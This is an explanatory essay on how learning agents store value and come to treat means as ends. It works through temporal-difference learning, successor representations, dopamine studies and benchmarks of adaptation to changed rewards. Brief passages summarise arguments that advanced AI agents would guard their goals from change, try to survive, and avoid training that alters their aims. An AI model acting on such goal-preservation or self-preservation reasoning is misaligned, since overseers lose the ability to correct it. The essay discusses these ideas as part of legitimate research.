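# How stored instrumental value comes to work like a terminal value in learning agents

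## Means, ends and stored value

Something has instrumental value when its worth comes only from what it leads to. It has terminal value (also called intrinsic or final value) for an agent that pursues it for its own sake. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Agents that learn from experience often store an estimate of how useful something has been and later act on that estimate without working out again what the thing is useful for.

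Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the two kinds of value with a shopping trip. Someone wants chocolate, which the supermarket has. They can drive there, but they need keys to open the car door, so they put the keys in their pocket. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. Driving there is now pointless, so the person takes the keys out again and orders a chocolate pizza. The keys had been valuable because a chain of beliefs linked them to the chocolate. The person still had the whole chain in mind, so they stopped wanting the keys when they learned that the chocolate was gone.

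### A decision system with no means in it

English uses the same verb for both kinds of value. "I want to save my sister's life" and "I want to give my sister penicillin" look alike, although nobody wants a sister full of penicillin as such. To pull the two apart, Yudkowsky describes a decision system with four elements:

- a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies)
- a list of actions (give penicillin, withhold it)
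- a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome (1 if she lives, 0 if she dies)
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome after each action (she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not).

For each action, the system multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, then adds the products to get the action's expected utility. It picks the action with the highest expected utility. Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the system chooses to give the sister the drug.

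Terminal values have a clear place here in the utility function, but they need not be overriding. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, then "she recovers and the Earth is gone" is another outcome with its own utility, and the system may well prefer to avoid it. It would still value her life for its own sake, but the loss of the Earth would outweigh it.

The system has no place for instrumental values, because its actions lead straight to outcomes, with no events in between that could serve as means. Penicillin itself has no utility. If the system's beliefs change so that the two sets of probabilities are swapped, withholding the drug scores 0.9 and the system withholds it, but its utility function stays the same.

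Instrumental values become useful when a planner has limited computing power. The number of possible plans usually grows exponentially with their length. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4¹⁰ ten-step plans, a little over a million. If the planner knows that every good plan passes through one particular midpoint after five steps, it can search the 1,024 ways of reaching the midpoint and the 1,024 ways of continuing from there, about two thousand in all. In Yudkowsky's general version, where the network of causes is regular enough, some state B tends to lead to C however B was reached. A planner that wants C can first find a B that leads to C, and then an A that leads to B. On Yudkowsky's account, B's instrumental value is only an aid to computing plans efficiently, and the planner should drop it wherever the regularity fails.

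The shortcut sometimes fails. Being inside the car normally leads to the supermarket, but a driver would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to get in. Yudkowsky writes that one then has to "toss away the cached value and compute out the actual expected utility". In programming, a cache stores the results of earlier computations for reuse. Here the cached value is the general rating "being in the car is good". Computing the actual expected utility means working out which outcomes this particular act would probably lead to and weighing them by their utilities. To do this, an agent must notice that the shortcut has failed and still have the utilities and probabilities needed for a new answer. A person on the way to buy chocolate can meet both conditions, but a learning agent may meet neither.

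A second essay by Yudkowsky, *Leaky Generalizations* (2007), gives a reason to expect such breakdowns often. In its example, a box holds a million dollars, and a dozen keys control a machine that can open it. Several sequences of key-presses open the box, but a sufficiently wrong one burns the money. Someone who understands the machine can describe the good sequences briefly, as those that make it open the box, but that description refers to the machine. An accurate description that mentions only the keys would have to be a giant table listing the result of every sequence. A short rule such as "Press any key three times" might work for nearly all the keys and fail on one that burns the money at a single press. A stored value is like such a rule because it attaches worth to a state or an act and leaves out the machinery that gave it that worth. Unless the agent has stored a value for every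 case, some of its stored values are likely to be misleading.

A planner need not turn means into ends. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cared only about spreading its genes would still eat, even if it didn't value eating for itself, because it would foresee what eating leads to. People likewise open car doors without valuing open car doors for themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the same distinction for advanced artificial agents in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that such an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The argument doesn't extend to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will routinely change as it learns more. Bostrom also notes that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival, while an artificial agent that placed none on it would still, in a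 wide range of conditions, try to survive to achieve its other goals. Seeing that both avoid danger would therefore not be enough to show that they value survival differently.

### Reward, value and policy

Yudkowsky's system makes a single choice, but learning agents act repeatedly, and researchers usually describe their situation as a Markov decision process. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

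In a simple example, an agent starts at the entrance of a corridor that contains a key and a locked door with a prize behind it. The agent walks to the key and picks it up, walks to the door and unlocks it, then steps through and takes the prize, which ends the episode. The state has to include whether the agent is holding the key, because the agent's prospects at the door depend on it.

Reward is the number the agent receives at a step. In the corridor, it is 1 for taking the prize and 0 for everything else. These rewards represent the ends of the task, so only the prize, and not the key or the door, has value in itself. The task's designer chooses the rewards, but that choice does not by itself determine what an agent pursues after training.

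A policy is a rule that gives an action, or odds over actions, for each situation. The return is the total reward from some moment onward, usually with discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ times its face value. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and acts by that policy:

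$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward for taking action *a* in a given state, and 𝔼 is the average over randomness in the world and in the policy. If γ = 0.9 and the policy is to go straight to the key, then the door, then the prize, standing at the open door has value 1, having just picked up the key has value 0.9, and standing at the entrance has value 0.81. The key brings no reward of its own, so all of its 0.9 is instrumental value.

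If a side room contains a coin, and picking it up gives an immediate reward of 0.9 and ends the episode, then standing next to the coin also has value 0.9. In this task the coin is an end and the key is a means, but the two states have the same value. A table of state values stores only one number per state, so it doesn't record the difference. Yudkowsky's system rules out this confusion by treating utility, which belongs to outcomes, and expected utility, which belongs to actions, as different types. Both are numbers, but neither converts into the other, just as wind speed doesn't convert into temperature. Utilities are used to calculate expected utilities, but expected utilities don't change utilities.

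Yudkowsky suspects that the human brain does not keep terminal and instrumental values apart very well either. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different sorts of belief, although people who want to ban guns mostly want it as a means to something else. He also doubts that people store the whole history of how they came to hold their values. That history can be called provenance, which for a value estimate is the record of the later rewards it came from. The formula above defines value entirely in terms of later rewards, but it produces a single number, which an agent can keep without the record.

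How much of the record an agent has available depends on how it learns. A model-based agent learns where its actions lead and what rewards follow, and it plans by using this model to predict consequences when it makes a decision. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of a driver who represents that turning left at an intersection leads to Cedar Street and, separately, how desirable Cedar Street is. A model-free agent has no such model. It estimates how much reward tends to follow an action or a state, adjusts these estimates with experience (often by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one) and takes the action with the highest estimate. A model-free driver would store a high value for "turn left here" without representing where the turn leads. Planning is slower than looking up a stored value, but it preserves the reasons for an action,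 so a model-based driver who learns that Cedar Street is closed can lower the value of the left turn without having to try it first.

### Actions, numbers and goals

An agent can store what it has learned as an action for a situation, a number for a state, or a goal. These forms may differ in how closely they resemble an end.

A stored action only links a situation to a response, such as walking forward at the entrance. Drummond and Niv (2020) give the example of people who have moved house but still take the turn to their old address. Such habits form through repetition and because the action has led to good results in the past. They can be sensitive to surroundings, since someone walking home out of habit still turns at the correct corner. But the link itself does not include the action's result. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes two tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through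 possible continuations for the best move and one that looks up its move in a table. They play identically, but only the player that searches seems, intuitively, to be driven by a goal. If the rules changed so that three in a row lost the game, the searching player could use the new rules at once, while the other would keep playing the old moves from its table.

A stored number rates a state, such as 0.9 for having the key. Unlike a stored action, it allows comparisons. An agent in an unfamiliar spot can use the number to choose a move that gets it the key, provided it knows which move would do so. (Many model-free agents avoid the need for this knowledge by storing a number for each action in each state.) *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning differs from habit, though researchers often treat them as the same thing. According to the paper, model-free learning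 depends throughout on how rewarding the outcomes of behavior have been, whereas a habit in the strict sense is independent of its outcome. On that view, a stored number retains some information about what was worth having, unlike a stored action.

A stored goal, such as getting a key, is a target that the agent selects actions to reach. If someone blocks the usual path, an agent with this goal can look for a detour, and if someone moves the key, it can search for it. It may also take on further means, such as fetching a ladder, only to get the key. A stored goal therefore looks much more like an end than a number in a table does, because agents find new means to their ends.

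But the form of a stored item doesn't by itself determine whether it is a means or an end. The person with the car keys also had a goal, getting the keys, and dropped it within seconds of hearing the news. That goal stayed a means because it was still linked to the chocolate. An agent could likewise store "get the key" and check before every trip that the prize is still behind the door. The doubtful cases are those where the link is gone but the agent keeps pursuing the goal.

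Terminalization is the process by which something pursued as a means comes to be pursued as if it were an end. The words "as if" leave room for disagreement about whether an agent that stores the value of a means and forgets the reason for it has gained a new end. Suppose an agent learns to walk down a corridor and pick up a key in order to get a prize, and keeps doing so after the prize is permanently removed. It may now want the key for its own sake, or it may be acting on an old estimate of the key's value, which a few trips without a prize would correct. In the second case, it would be an exaggeration to say that the agent has a new end. Its first few trips would look the same in either case.

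## How temporal-difference learning stores value and drops the reason

A model-free agent has to estimate from experience what holding the key is worth. With a Monte Carlo method, it waits until each episode ends, totals the discounted reward that arrived after it picked up the key, and moves its estimate toward that total. An agent using temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts its estimate for a state as soon as it moves to the next one, using the estimate it already has for that next state.

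Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD method immediately raises its prediction for days like Monday. A method that learns from final outcomes waits until Saturday, then raises or lowers the prediction depending on whether it rains.

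The idea predates Sutton's paper: Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program adjusted its rating of each position toward its rating of the next, and Ian Witten proposed a version for discounted totals in 1977. But according to Sutton, nobody had proved that any TD method arrives at correct predictions. He proved that for Markov processes in which every sequence eventually ends, the predictions of the simplest TD method converge, on average, to the true expected outcomes if the step size is small enough.

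### One step of learning

In current notation, the update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the stored value on the left. The terms are:

- *V(s)*, the stored estimate for the state the agent has just left
- *r*, the reward it received on that step
- *γV(s′)*, the stored estimate for the state it has just entered, discounted by one step
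- *α*, the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves.

The sum *r* + *γV(s′)* is the target, and the bracketed expression, the target minus the old estimate, is the TD error. It is positive when the step went better than the old estimate implied and negative when it went worse. With α = 1, the agent would replace its old estimate with the target. With a smaller α, one unlucky trip changes the estimate less.

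The target has this form because the true value of a state is the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the state that follows:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r + \gamma v_\pi(s')\,]$$

The agent does not have access to the average reward or the true value of the next state, so it uses the single reward it just received in place of the average and its stored estimate in place of the true value.

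The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* calls this a bootstrapping method because each update is based partly on an existing estimate. This lets an agent reuse what it has already learned. In the chapter's example, a commuter who can predict the drive home well moves to a new office but still joins the highway at the same place. The old estimates from the highway onward are still good, so the commuter can use them to learn how long the drive takes from the new parking lot.

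TD learning can also make better use of a single experience. In one of Sutton's examples, a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90% of the time. In one game, a position the player has never seen leads to this bad position, but the player happens to win anyway. A method that learns from final results would rate the new position as a winning one. TD learning rates it as bad because it led to a bad position, and in Sutton's words "what happened after that is irrelevant". He adds that TD learning could do worse than the other method if the bad position always led to a win when the player reached it from the new one. This exception can't arise in the corridor, because the state there includes whatever matters about the past.

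Estimates learned from other estimates must also be tied to something outside them. Samuel's program adjusted its ratings to agree with later ratings, but it never set the rating of a final position to the result of the game. If it had given every position the same rating, the ratings would have agreed perfectly, but the program would have played terribly. To discourage useless ratings, Samuel included a fixed term for having more pieces than the opponent, but the program still sometimes got worse during long sessions of playing itself. Sutton suggests that its ratings may have settled into a pattern that changed little from move to move and had little to do with winning. In the corridor, the reward for the prize prevents this.

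### Three trips down the corridor

Suppose the prize now gives a reward of 10, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every stored value starting at 0. On each trip the agent passes through three states: standing at the entrance, holding the key, and standing at the open door. The state after the prize always has value 0.

On the first trip, the agent gets no reward for moving from the entrance to the key or from the key to the door, and all the stored values are 0, so it learns nothing from either move. It then takes the prize and gets a reward of 10. The door's stored value was 0, so the TD error is 10, and the door's value rises by half of that, to 5.

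On the second trip, the agent leaves the key state and arrives at a door worth 5. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the key's value rises from 0 to 2.25, although the agent received no reward on that step. At the door, the error is now 10 − 5 = 5, and the door's value rises to 7.5.

On the third trip, the entrance gains value for the first time. Its target is 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.025, and its value rises halfway there, to 1.01. The key's target is 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75, which lifts its value to 4.5, and the door's value rises to 8.75.

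| Trips completed | Entrance | Holding the key | At the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| 10 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 9.99 |
| Limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Once the values converge, each one equals its target (0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1), so every TD error is zero.

The effect of the prize moves back only one state per trip. Sutton points out that an agent could avoid the delay by waiting for the episode to end and then updating the states in reverse order. In the corridor, a single reverse pass after the first trip would give the door 5, the key 2.25 and the entrance 1.01. But the agent would have to keep the whole episode in memory. A compromise is to update several recent states at every step, with smaller changes for older ones. Sutton tested such methods on random walks through five states. A moderate version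 of the compromise made the smallest errors after one pass through ten walks, but the one-step method did best when he repeated the same walks until the estimates stopped changing.

### Two corridors with the same table

In the corridor above, the key is worth 9 only because of the prize. In a second building, the key is an end in itself. Once the agent has the key, the next step gives a reward of 9 for having it, and the episode ends. The open door is in a separate room, where the agent starts some episodes and takes a prize of 10. After enough training, the agent has learned the same values in both buildings: 8.1 at the entrance, 9 with the key and 10 at the door.

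The calculations behind the 9 are different:

- where the key leads to the prize, V(key) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- where the key itself pays, V(key) = 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9

Someone who inspected only the table could not tell which building the agent had trained in. Nor could they rule out any other combination in which *r* + 0.9*V(s′)* equals 9, such as a key that gives a reward of 4.5 and leads to a state worth 5. The update adds the reward to the discounted next value and stores only the effect of the sum, without recording the two parts separately.

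Repeated visits lose more information, because after many updates a stored value is a weighted average of all its past targets. With α = 0.5, the latest target has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, the one before that an eighth, and so on. Only the average is stored, so the individual targets can't be recovered. You also can't tell from the value how much experience produced it. The key's value is 4.5 after one trip in the building where the key gives a reward of 9, and it is also 4.5 after three trips toward the prize.

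An agent may have this information elsewhere, such as in a log of its trips or a model of the building. If it has only the table, it can't tell where the key's value came from. This does no harm as long as the building stays the same, since the agent should pick up the key in both buildings. It matters if someone removes the prize, because the key is then worthless in one building and still worth 9 in the other.

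Dropping the reason saves a great deal of memory. Sutton compares TD learning with a method that estimates the probability of moving between each pair of states and calculates its predictions from those probabilities. For *n* states, that method needs memory proportional to *n*² and perhaps *n*³ operations each time new data arrive, while TD learning needs only about *n* of each. With 1,000 states, TD learning stores about a thousand numbers and the other method about a million. Yet Sutton proves that if one-step TD learning goes through the same data repeatedly, its predictions converge to exactly those that the estimated probabilities would give, even though it never stores those probabilities.

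### Representations that keep part of the reason

Agents can also store more than one number per state without keeping a full model. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which describes a state by the states that tend to follow it. It splits the value of a state into two parts:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

Here *R(s′)* is the reward the agent expects on its next step from state *s′*. *M(s,s′)* is the number of visits to *s′* the agent can expect when starting from *s*, with later visits discounted. The starting state counts as a visit.

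This is enough to distinguish the two buildings. Where the key leads to the prize, an agent holding the key expects 1 visit to the key state and 0.9 discounted visits to the door. The reward is 0 at the key and 10 at the door, so the key's value is 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Where the key itself is rewarding, the agent expects 1 visit to the key state and none to the door. The reward is 9 at the key and 10 at the door, so the value is 1 × 9 + 0 × 10 = 9. Both values are 9, but the agent's expected visits and rewards show whether the value comes from the key or from the door.

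An agent can learn *M* by a TD rule that uses the expected visits from the next state to correct the expected visits from the current one. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) write in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that *M* needs *n*² entries for *n* states. Calculating a value from *M* still takes only one round of multiplying and adding, whereas a planner would have to work through the future step by step.

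The successor representation also leaves out part of the reason. Each entry of *M* adds up visits over all routes and all future times, so the agent doesn't store separately which step leads to which. The entries also depend on the policy, so an agent that learned them while wandering at random would have different expectations from one that walked straight to the prize. Russek and colleagues found that, as a result, an agent using this representation can respond at once to some changes in reward but not to a newly blocked path. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports a similar difficulty in people. The researchers who demonstrated that difficulty called it a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

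An agent can instead track only the kinds of reward that matter to it. *Reward Bases* describes a method that stores a separate value for each type of reward, so a place might have one value for food and another for water. In tasks where the worth of the outcomes changes, the method performs as well as the successor representation with much less computation. In one test environment, a room with 36 locations and three types of object, it stores three values for each location, or 108 numbers, while a full successor representation has 1,296. The agent knows which type of reward a value came from, but not where the reward was.

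Another approach is to store separate values for each goal. Nangue Tasse, Rosman and James (2022), in *World Value Functions*, define an agent's goals as the states in which it has seen an episode end. The agent stores a value for every combination of state, goal and action. During learning, it gives itself a large penalty whenever it ends an episode at a goal other than the one it was aiming for, so the values stored for each goal show how to reach that goal. An action's ordinary value is the highest of its values across all goals.

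The method doesn't discount, so an agent holding the key would store a value of 10 under the prize, which identifies the goal that the value serves. If the building also had a coin worth 9 that the agent could still go back for, and walking carried no penalty, it would store a 9 under the coin. When only the rewards at the end of an episode change, the agent can adjust the values under each goal by the change in that goal's reward, without relearning the routes. The key would be a separate goal only in a building where episodes end on it, as they do where the key itself gives a reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove these properties only for deterministic environments.

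The table needs one entry for every combination of state, goal and action. If every state can be a goal, its size again grows with the square of the number of states. The larger table is not necessarily slower to learn. In a test environment of four connected rooms, an agent learning these values needed less experience than one learning ordinary values. The researchers suspect that aiming for many different goals made it explore better.

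### Prediction errors and learned value in the brain

The TD errors in the corridor also move backward as the agent learns. Over the first three trips, the error on taking the prize shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The error on the step from the key to the door rises from 0 to 4.5 on the second trip and stays there on the third, when an error of about 2 first appears at the entrance. Eventually the agent predicts everything that happens inside the corridor, and these errors disappear. But if it can't predict when it will next reach the entrance, arriving there produces a positive error every time, because the entrance is the first sign of the prize. Taking the prize no longer produces any error.

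Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave similarly. According to *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, many experiments have shown animals arbitrary pictures on a screen before giving them drops of juice. Early in training, the neurons respond strongly to the unexpected juice, but later they respond to the earliest picture that predicts it. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely matched the calculated TD error. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* adds that responses to predictive signals are the same in kind as responses to rewards, apart from a reduction for delay. If so, the dopamine signal, like the value table, doesn't distinguish a means from an end.

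It is less clear that the signal travels backward step by step, as in the corridor. If it did, activity shortly before a possible reward should be higher after a rewarded trial than after an unrewarded one. *Evidence that the delay-period activity of dopamine neurons corresponds to reward uncertainty* found no such difference in 28 neurons.

A more speculative account of human motivation combines learned value with inborn drives. It proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem directly detect some good and bad events, such as water on a thirsty person's tongue. These circuits provide little information about whether a line of thought on a math problem is promising, so the brain has to rely on a learned estimate. In this account, how appealing a thought is depends on a weighted average of the inborn signal and the learned estimate, with weights that change with the situation. When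 the inborn signal dominates, it corrects the learned estimate directly. Otherwise, later estimates correct earlier ones, as in TD learning on a step that brings no reward.

Temporal-difference learning explains how people can want something without enjoying it. Someone who is cold will climb the stairs to fetch a sweater, even though this is unpleasant, because the learned estimate of the climb's value outweighs the discomfort. A stored value can drive behavior by itself for a while, but it can still be corrected. For example, remembering a massage can be motivating, but less so after the person has dwelt on the memory many times.

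Experiments on mice challenge the part of this account that relies on TD learning. In simple TD models, the response to a predictive signal grows while the response to the reward shrinks. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* measured dopamine activity in the ventral striatum. The response to an expected reward fell within a single session, but the response to the odor that predicted it took weeks to develop. The mice had learned to lick in anticipation long before that, so something other than this slow signal must have guided their early behavior. An account with several learning processes might fit the finding, but it would have to specify which of them learned so quickly.

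### Reward as a cause of learning

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that many trained systems don't want reward, and so don't treat things like the key and the prize as just means of getting it. Their argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, rather than agents that choose actions by looking up predicted rewards in a table. In such methods, reward changes the agent. When the agent takes the prize, training strengthens the computations that led there, such as recognizing the key and walking toward it. If none of those computations involved thinking about reward, there is no particular reason to expect the agent to start aiming at reward.

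Suppose the corridor also contains a button that delivers the same reward as the prize. On this argument, an agent that has learned to fetch prizes and can foresee the button's effects might not press it, because pressing it would train the agent to press buttons and it would then fetch fewer prizes. If taking the prize was the only way to get reward in training, and the prize was the only red object in the building, then selecting for agents that got a lot of reward also selected, just as strongly, for taking prizes and for reaching red objects. The argument also allows for an agent that comes to pursue the key, if training strengthened key-seeking.

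The conclusion is harder to draw for an agent that uses a TD table, because the table's entries are explicit predictions of reward. If such an agent chose its actions by the table and happened to press the button, it would store a high value for pressing it and then tend to press it again. Proofs that such agents find the best policy assume that they explore enough to discover rewards like this one. The alignment researchers answer that agents in the real world can't try everything, and that a capable agent would avoid experiments it expected to change its aims.

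The argument is weakest for language models. It depends on the agent having no thoughts about reward early in training, so that training has none to strengthen. But before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already learned from text that includes explanations of reward and of how developers train AI systems. It could therefore think about earning reward from the start, and training would strengthen those thoughts whenever they led to rewarded actions. A leading proponent of the argument accepted this point in 2025 and now regards how often this happens as an empirical question.

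## Stored values after the reward or the environment changes

Suppose the corridor agent has finished learning, so its table holds 8.1 for the entrance, 9 for holding the key and 10 for standing at the open door. Then someone permanently removes the prize. All three numbers are now stale, meaning they no longer match the rewards the agent can get.

The agent's stored values haven't changed yet, so it still walks to the key, unlocks the door and finds no reward. The first two steps produce no TD error because the stored values are still consistent with one another. At the door, the agent gets 0 where it expected 10, and with a step size of 0.5 the door's value falls to 5. On the second trip, the key's target is 4.5 because the door is now worth 5, so the key's value falls to 6.75. The entrance's value doesn't fall until the third trip.

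| Trips without the prize | Entrance | Holding the key | At the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.09 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 4.05 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Once the prize is removed, the values fall exactly as fast as they rose, so a state loses in the first five trips all the value it gained in its first five trips with the prize.

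A planner can do better if someone tells it about the change. In its model, the entrance leads to the key, the key to the door, and the door to a prize worth 10. The planner replaces the 10 with 0 and recalculates the values of all three states as 0 before taking a step. The TD agent can't use the same information because its table has no separate entry for the prize.

In the other building, where the key itself gives a reward of 9, removing the prize doesn't change the key's stored value. The agent still receives 9 each time it picks up the key, so more experience doesn't lower that value. Ten trips after the prize disappears, this key is still worth 9, while the key that only led to the prize is worth 0.10. Experience can therefore distinguish a means from an end even though the table of stored values can't, but the agent has to make the wasted trips first.

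### When experience does not correct the value

An agent updates a state's value only when it leaves that state. Suppose that, after the prize disappears, something always interrupts the trip just after the agent picks up the key. The agent never sees the empty room or takes the step that would lower the key's value. The key's value stays at 9 and the entrance's at 8.1, and the TD error is zero no matter how many times the agent fetches the key.

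The agent may also choose to stop visiting the key. Suppose a coin in a side room is worth 4 to an agent at the entrance. After three trips without the prize, the agent still values heading for the key slightly more, at 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. It makes a fourth trip, the key's value drops to 2.81, and from then on the agent goes for the coin. The key's stored value stays at 2.81 indefinitely, although the key is now worth nothing. If someone later puts the prize back, 2.81 will be far too low, but an agent that never explores won't correct it.

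Sometimes a stored value stays the same because the agent has stopped learning. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that most deployed deep-learning models can't adapt during deployment, because their developers treat deployment as "test time". An agent whose value table is no longer updated would see the empty room on every trip and still rate the door at 10.

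Learning can also fade gradually. Many methods shrink the step size over time so that the estimates settle, which makes sense only if the environment stays the same. With a step size of 0.01, the door's value takes 69 trips to halve. If the agent instead averages all the outcomes it has seen, then after a thousand trips with the prize, it takes another thousand without it for the door's value to fall to 5.

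One remedy is to let values fade when the agent has no recent evidence for them. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, draw states at random during training and pull their values slightly toward a fixed baseline, such as 0. Ordinary learning restores the values of states the agent keeps visiting, while the values of other states drift to the baseline. The researchers tested this in six environments where either the physics drifted or the reward switched, for example between two landing pads or two boxes. Adding the decay improved on the original algorithm in all six. However, PPO, which learns only from fresh experience, got the highest return in three of them. PPO failed to learn the task with the boxes.

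Their analysis also shows that forgetting reduces the guaranteed bound on the error only if the old value is likely to be further from the truth than the baseline is. An agent usually can't tell whether that holds. Fading also doesn't depend on where a value came from. At a rate of 10% per step, the stored value of an unvisited key drops from 9 to 3.1 after ten steps, even in the building where the key actually gives a reward of 9.

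### Changes of reward and changes of route

Taking away the prize changes the reward but leaves the route intact. Someone could instead change the lock, so that the prize is still there but the key no longer opens the door. Both changes make the key worthless. After either change, a planner can correct its model and recalculate, while a TD agent has to relearn its values step by step.

The successor representation handles the two changes differently because it stores expected visits and rewards separately. From the entrance, the agent expects 0.81 discounted visits to the open door, so the entrance is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Suppose someone sets the agent down at the open door a few times and it learns that the reward there is now 0. The next time it stands at the entrance, it calculates 0.81 × 0 = 0, without having to walk the corridor again first.

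An agent's stored summary of where the corridor leads can become outdated, just as a stored value can. Suppose the prize stays in place but the lock is changed. Someone hands the agent the key and lets it try the door until it learns that the key no longer opens it. The expected visits from the key to the open door fall from 0.9 to about 0. But the entrance has its own stored figure of 0.81, which the agent updates only when it sets out from the entrance, so it still values the entrance at 8.1. One walk from the entrance to the key would halve that figure and lower the entrance's value to about 4.05.

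Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test how people store what they have learned. In their first experiment, 58 participants played twenty short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture they preferred. Next they saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games the researchers had swapped the rewards at the ends, and in others they had swapped the links, so that each middle picture led to the other sequence's ending. Either change reversed which starting picture was better. The participants then rated the starting pictures again, without having seen them since the change.

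A pure TD learner would not change its rating after either the rewards or the links were swapped, and a planner would change it equally after both. A pure successor representation would respond only to the swapped rewards. The participants responded to both changes, but more strongly to the swapped rewards (*t*(57) = 2.89, *p* < 0.01). They also took longer to answer when the links had changed. Their ratings shifted much more after swapped links than in control games where nothing had changed (*t*(57) = 9.05), so the successor representation alone can't explain the results either. A mixture of the successor representation and planning fitted the results.

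People may just learn new rewards more easily than new links, which would also explain these results. In the second experiment, the researchers analyzed results from 88 participants, who moved through the rooms of a castle, choosing a route to a final room with a reward. This experiment added a third kind of change, in which a large new reward appeared in a final room that participants had learned to avoid. This changed the best choice in a middle room, which in turn changed the best choice at the start. Only a reward had changed, but the old expectations about which rooms would follow were now wrong.

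People found this as hard as a change in the links. The odds that they switched their first choice were roughly twice as high after an ordinary reward change as after either of these two changes, which did not differ significantly. If the difficulty lay in learning about links, the new reward should have caused little trouble. The result therefore favors the view that people partly rely on cached expectations about where their choices lead.

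### Testing artificial agents with a local change

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a similar test for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. An agent learns a task with two goals at opposite ends, where goal A pays 4 and goal B pays 2, so from almost everywhere it should head for A. The researchers then cut A's reward to 1 and start the agent only in a small zone around A that it can't leave. It can discover that A now pays less, but it can't revisit the rest of the space. Finally they put it back in the middle and check whether it heads for B.

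The score, LoCA regret, adds up training steps, weighted by how often the agent still fails to reach B in time. On a small grid, a planner that learned a one-step model and recalculated all its values scored 0, even when it learned the model ten times more slowly. The TD methods Sarsa and Q-learning scored about 14,900 and 39,500. Having a model did not guarantee a low score. An agent whose model predicted five steps ahead scored about 34,800, compared with 1,700 for a similar agent with a one-step model. A five-step prediction depends on how the agent behaves during those steps, so it reflects the old policy, much like the successor representation.

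The researchers also tested MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model and searches with it, on a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best score was about 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero had set records on Atari games, but it needed extra training to respond fully to one changed reward.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test pass or fail. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their environment from images, both failed it in a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target. These agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and repeatedly retrain their model on samples from it. When the researchers kept the whole buffer, old records of high reward at goal A outweighed the new ones, and the model continued to predict too much reward there.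 When they cleared the buffer at the time of the change, the model learned the right reward at A but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

A partial update can be worse than none. In a grid version of the test, Sarsa kept walking to goal A and collected its reward of 1. Two of the model-based agents, which had revised only some of their values, mostly wandered back and forth and collected nothing.

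*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) presents a way around the problem with the buffer. When new experience comes in, the method deletes old records only from nearby states, so new records of goal A replace the old ones while records of the rest of the space stay. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better. However, the agent has to learn which states are near each other from random wandering at the start of training, which may not cover a large environment.

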